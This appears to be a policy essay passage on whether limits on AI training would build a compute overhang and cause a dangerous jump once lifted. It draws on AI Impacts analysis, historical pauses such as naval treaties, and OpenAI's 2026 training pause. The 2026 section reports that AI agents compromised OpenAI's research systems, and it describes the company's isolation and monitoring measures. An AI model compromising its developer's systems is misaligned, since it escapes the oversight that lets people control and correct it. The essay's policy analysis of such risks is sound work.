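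MIRI outlines gradual steps toward its treaty, which give a rough measure of progress. The US and Chinese governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most capable systems and announce large training runs in advance. Only then would they negotiate limits that each could verify. So far they have a promise about military decisions and a plan for a channel. Nothing they have announced would limit training runs, research compute or chip production in both countries. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issue is tariffs.

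## Whether the remaining overhang would cause a dangerous jump

Partial limits leave an overhang of about fivefold to several hundredfold after three years, depending on their design. The overhang does harm only if developers use it to raise capabilities faster than safety researchers and governments can handle. The speed of that rise would depend partly on engineering and partly on how the limits end.

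### Full catch-up or a return to the old pace

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes after a pause. In one, the developer jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old pace from where it stopped, without a jump, so a three-year pause delays everything by three years.

To judge which model is closer, AI Impacts suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had spent the same compute in 2018. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 2.7-fold a year, which makes five years of better methods worth about 140 times more compute. By that estimate, the 2018 model would have been much weaker. Stored-up chips would therefore recover only part of the lost progress unless methods had also kept improving.

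Developers would also miss out on experience during a pause. A run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the same team had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. New models bring in revenue, attract staff and investors, and help with research, and a pause interrupts all of this. AI Impacts concludes that fully catching up after a pause is less realistic than it first seems. Under a ban on selling new models, developers would miss out on much less experience, because they could keep training them in private.

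These feedback effects could also speed up progress after a release, since each new model would help build the next. This is a bigger worry now than when AI Impacts published its analysis in 2023, because AI systems now do far more of the research.

### How quickly a developer could use the overhang

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat the largest training run of September 2025 in about two months, but would need two and a half years for a run 16 times as large. Finishing the larger run in three months would take about a million H100s. Colossus 2 already has more computing power than that, so its owner could start almost immediately.

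Most other developers would have to build or rearrange clusters first. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). After a pause, a company might own plenty of chips but have them spread across many places. It could still use them to answer customers' requests, which take only a few chips each, but a training run needs a very large number working closely together.

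Cost would slow some developers but probably not the richest. At 2025 prices, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion. If performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, the same computing power would cost a little over $9 billion three years later. That is not much more than the $7 billion that Pilz and colleagues estimate for the largest system in March 2025.

The run takes months, and developers often have to change their methods at a new scale. If a very large run fails, they lose the money and the time, so a careful developer would scale up in stages. One contributor to an online discussion of overhang argues that much of this work has to happen in sequence, so using up a large overhang might take nearly as long as ordinary progress would have. However, some methods help only in large runs, so a developer could gain more from scaling up than it expected from small tests.

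Nobody has measured how long all this would take, and the table shows why the duration matters. It assumes that hardware and methods return to their usual combined growth of 7.5-fold a year after release, and that developers catch up fully. Speed here means how fast capability grows. Because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, 15-fold growth a year is only about a third faster than 7.5-fold growth.

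| Overhang at release | Ordinary progress stored up | Speed if used up in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.8 years | 2.6 times normal | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 16x | 1.4 years | 3.7 times normal | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 27x | 1.6 years | 4.3 times normal | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 420x | 3 years | 7 times normal | 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

In the worst row, if developers need two years to catch up, they would reach one year's worth of ordinary progress about 3.4 years after the pause began, a delay of 2.4 years. But they would then make the next year's worth of progress in under five months. If the dangerous systems appeared in that stretch, safety researchers would have gained more than two years to prepare but lost seven months of work with the systems that mattered most.

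Whether a delay is worth some overhang depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker models. AI Impacts and felipecalerof both think time is most valuable when models are close to dangerous capabilities. Someone who thinks safety research on existing models carries over to stronger ones will accept some overhang for the delay. A short catch-up also matters little to anyone who already expected the last stretch of progress to be very fast even without a pause.

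### Overhang in other technologies

If overhang usually led to a jump, there should be examples in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for such cases in 135 entries from a database of costs and production volumes and 21 case studies of technical records, several hundred graphs in all. A case had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then fast growth back to the trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

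The closest historical match to a compute overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Military work had meanwhile produced the jet engine, and once drivers could get one, records rose very fast for two years. But they never quite reached the old trend, and another pause followed. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses and surges, but technical difficulties caused their pauses. After the United States repealed its alcohol ban in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

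The post suggests several reasons for the shortage of examples. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, they replaced it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled workers. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for the input, the input also improves more slowly.

These are good reasons to doubt that a jump is the normal result of a pause, which is all the post claims. The search is weaker evidence that a jump won't happen with AI, because the post doesn't say how many of the technologies had a pause with an outside cause. There may have been very few, in which case the land speed record could be one jump in a handful of real tests.

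### Warships after the naval treaties

A reader of the post proposed a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy until the end of 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War.

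According to the post, figures for total naval tonnage seemed to show overhang in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but in no other great power's. A specialist in naval history then convinced its author that the figures were unreliable, and in places wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist also argued that the United States would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, with or without a treaty. The American surge therefore can't show what effect ending the limits had.

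Britain gives a clearer view, because the treaty ended almost three years before Britain went to war. *Naval Building*, a newspaper report from July 1936, says the British planned to begin two battleships in January 1937, the earliest date the treaty allowed. Some countries had moved sooner. In 1934 The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* counted six modern battleships finished or under construction in Germany, France and Italy. Germany, which had not signed the Washington treaty, began first. France responded to Germany, and Italy responded to France with a bigger ship.

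But British industry could not respond quickly. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, describes how a lack of orders had shrunk the navy's suppliers. In 1918 five firms were making 44,000 tons of armour plate a year. After the treaty only three stayed in the business, with a combined capacity of about 3,500 tons. The navy subsidised new plant for another 18,000 tons, but it was still not fully working at the end of 1937. Gun mountings were a worse problem. Skilled workers had left the trade, deliveries were at least three months late by early 1938, and the navy had to reschedule its whole building programme around the delays.

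The Treasury also slowed Britain's naval buildup by refusing much of what the navy asked for, because it feared harming an economy still recovering from the Depression. Spending on naval equipment still doubled between the financial years ending in March 1937 and March 1939. There was therefore a surge when the limits ended, but it was slower and smaller than the navy wanted.

Hardly anyone except navies bought heavy armour, so the industry shrank under the treaty. Aircraft and their engines had other buyers and kept improving, as jet engines did while nobody was setting land speed records. In AI too, overhang seems most likely to build up in inputs that have other customers.

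The effect on AI chips could depend on what is limited. Under a cap on training runs, companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, so chips would resemble aircraft engines. Under limits on the chip supply itself, chipmakers would lose orders, staff and practice, as the armour firms did. The historical evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about Plan A*, but much less so about a cap on training alone.

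AI also differs from most of these technologies in that adding more of one input, compute, improves performance fairly directly. A jet engine was no use to a racing driver until someone had designed a car around it, but AI developers can move chips from serving customers to training without inventing anything, and capability has risen fairly predictably with compute. This is the best reason to expect a larger jump in AI than history suggests. The reason is weaker if the limits also reduce demand for chips, since manufacturers would then probably make fewer of them. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs.

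### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI's training interruptions in the summer of 2026 offer some direct evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

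An interruption this short, in which the company kept its chips, could not reveal much about overhang. At the usual 7.5-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises about 8% in two weeks, too little to tell apart from ordinary variation between models.

Research also continued. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which its median researcher's daily spending on AI coding agents rose from around $150 in early July to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is a poor measure of progress, and a new model may cost more to run, but the chart doesn't suggest that researchers were just waiting for training to restart.

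OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September isn't good evidence of rapid catching up, because by 7 August the company already had a version advanced enough to conclude that it might have critical cyber capabilities. A better test would compare how fast OpenAI's best models improved before and after the interruption, but its August statement came too early for that comparison.

The episode gives some evidence about how a pause ends. OpenAI restarted work under stricter rules than before, with stronger isolation for programs written by AI and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It also planned to gather evidence from smaller runs before starting the largest one. Both fit the AI Impacts observation that people rarely lift a ban completely. But one company made these choices while its rivals were still training, so a government could not count on every developer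 being as cautious when a worldwide limit ended.

### Releasing the overhang in steps

The best answer to critics who fear a jump is to release the overhang gradually. AI Impacts advises anyone designing a ceiling to plan what comes after it, such as a gradually rising ceiling or safety tests for each large run. A schedule lets governments choose which column of the table of speeds applies. If they spread even a 420-fold overhang over four years, progress would run at less than twice its usual speed. Barnett might reply that such a slow release is still a pause, but capability would rise faster than before the pause.

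A schedule works best for compute, which inspectors can count. Better methods are harder to release gradually, because every developer can use a published method as soon as governments permit it. Governments could compensate by lowering the compute cap. Suppose the methods banned over three years were together as useful as a 27-fold increase in compute. Governments could permit all of them and cut the FLOP cap to one twenty-seventh on the same day, leaving permitted effective compute unchanged, and then raise the cap in steps. This requires a reliable estimate of how much compute the methods are equivalent to, and a cap that still limits developers.

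Avoiding a dangerous jump therefore depends on someone being able to enforce the limits throughout the release. A three-year pause followed by a four-year release needs seven years of enforcement, during which cheating becomes easier as chips and methods improve. The limits can also end all at once if the law expires on a fixed date or a court strikes it down. Legislators can prevent some of these failures by writing the schedule of rising limits into the law from the start and making it the default if nobody renews the ban.

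The harder case is a limit that ends because governments no longer trust each other. One country might discover that another had been cheating, or a country outside the agreement might pull ahead, as when Germany's new warships led France and then Italy to build their own. Governments would then ignore any schedule for lifting the limit, and would probably spend far more than after a planned release. In Britain, the Treasury's limits on aircraft spending gave way in 1938, once war looked close.

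If a pause ended without controls, only engineering would limit how fast AI advanced, and the size of the overhang would matter most. Governments that doubt they can enforce a schedule to the end therefore have a strong reason to choose a pause that builds up little overhang, even if it allows more progress in the meantime.
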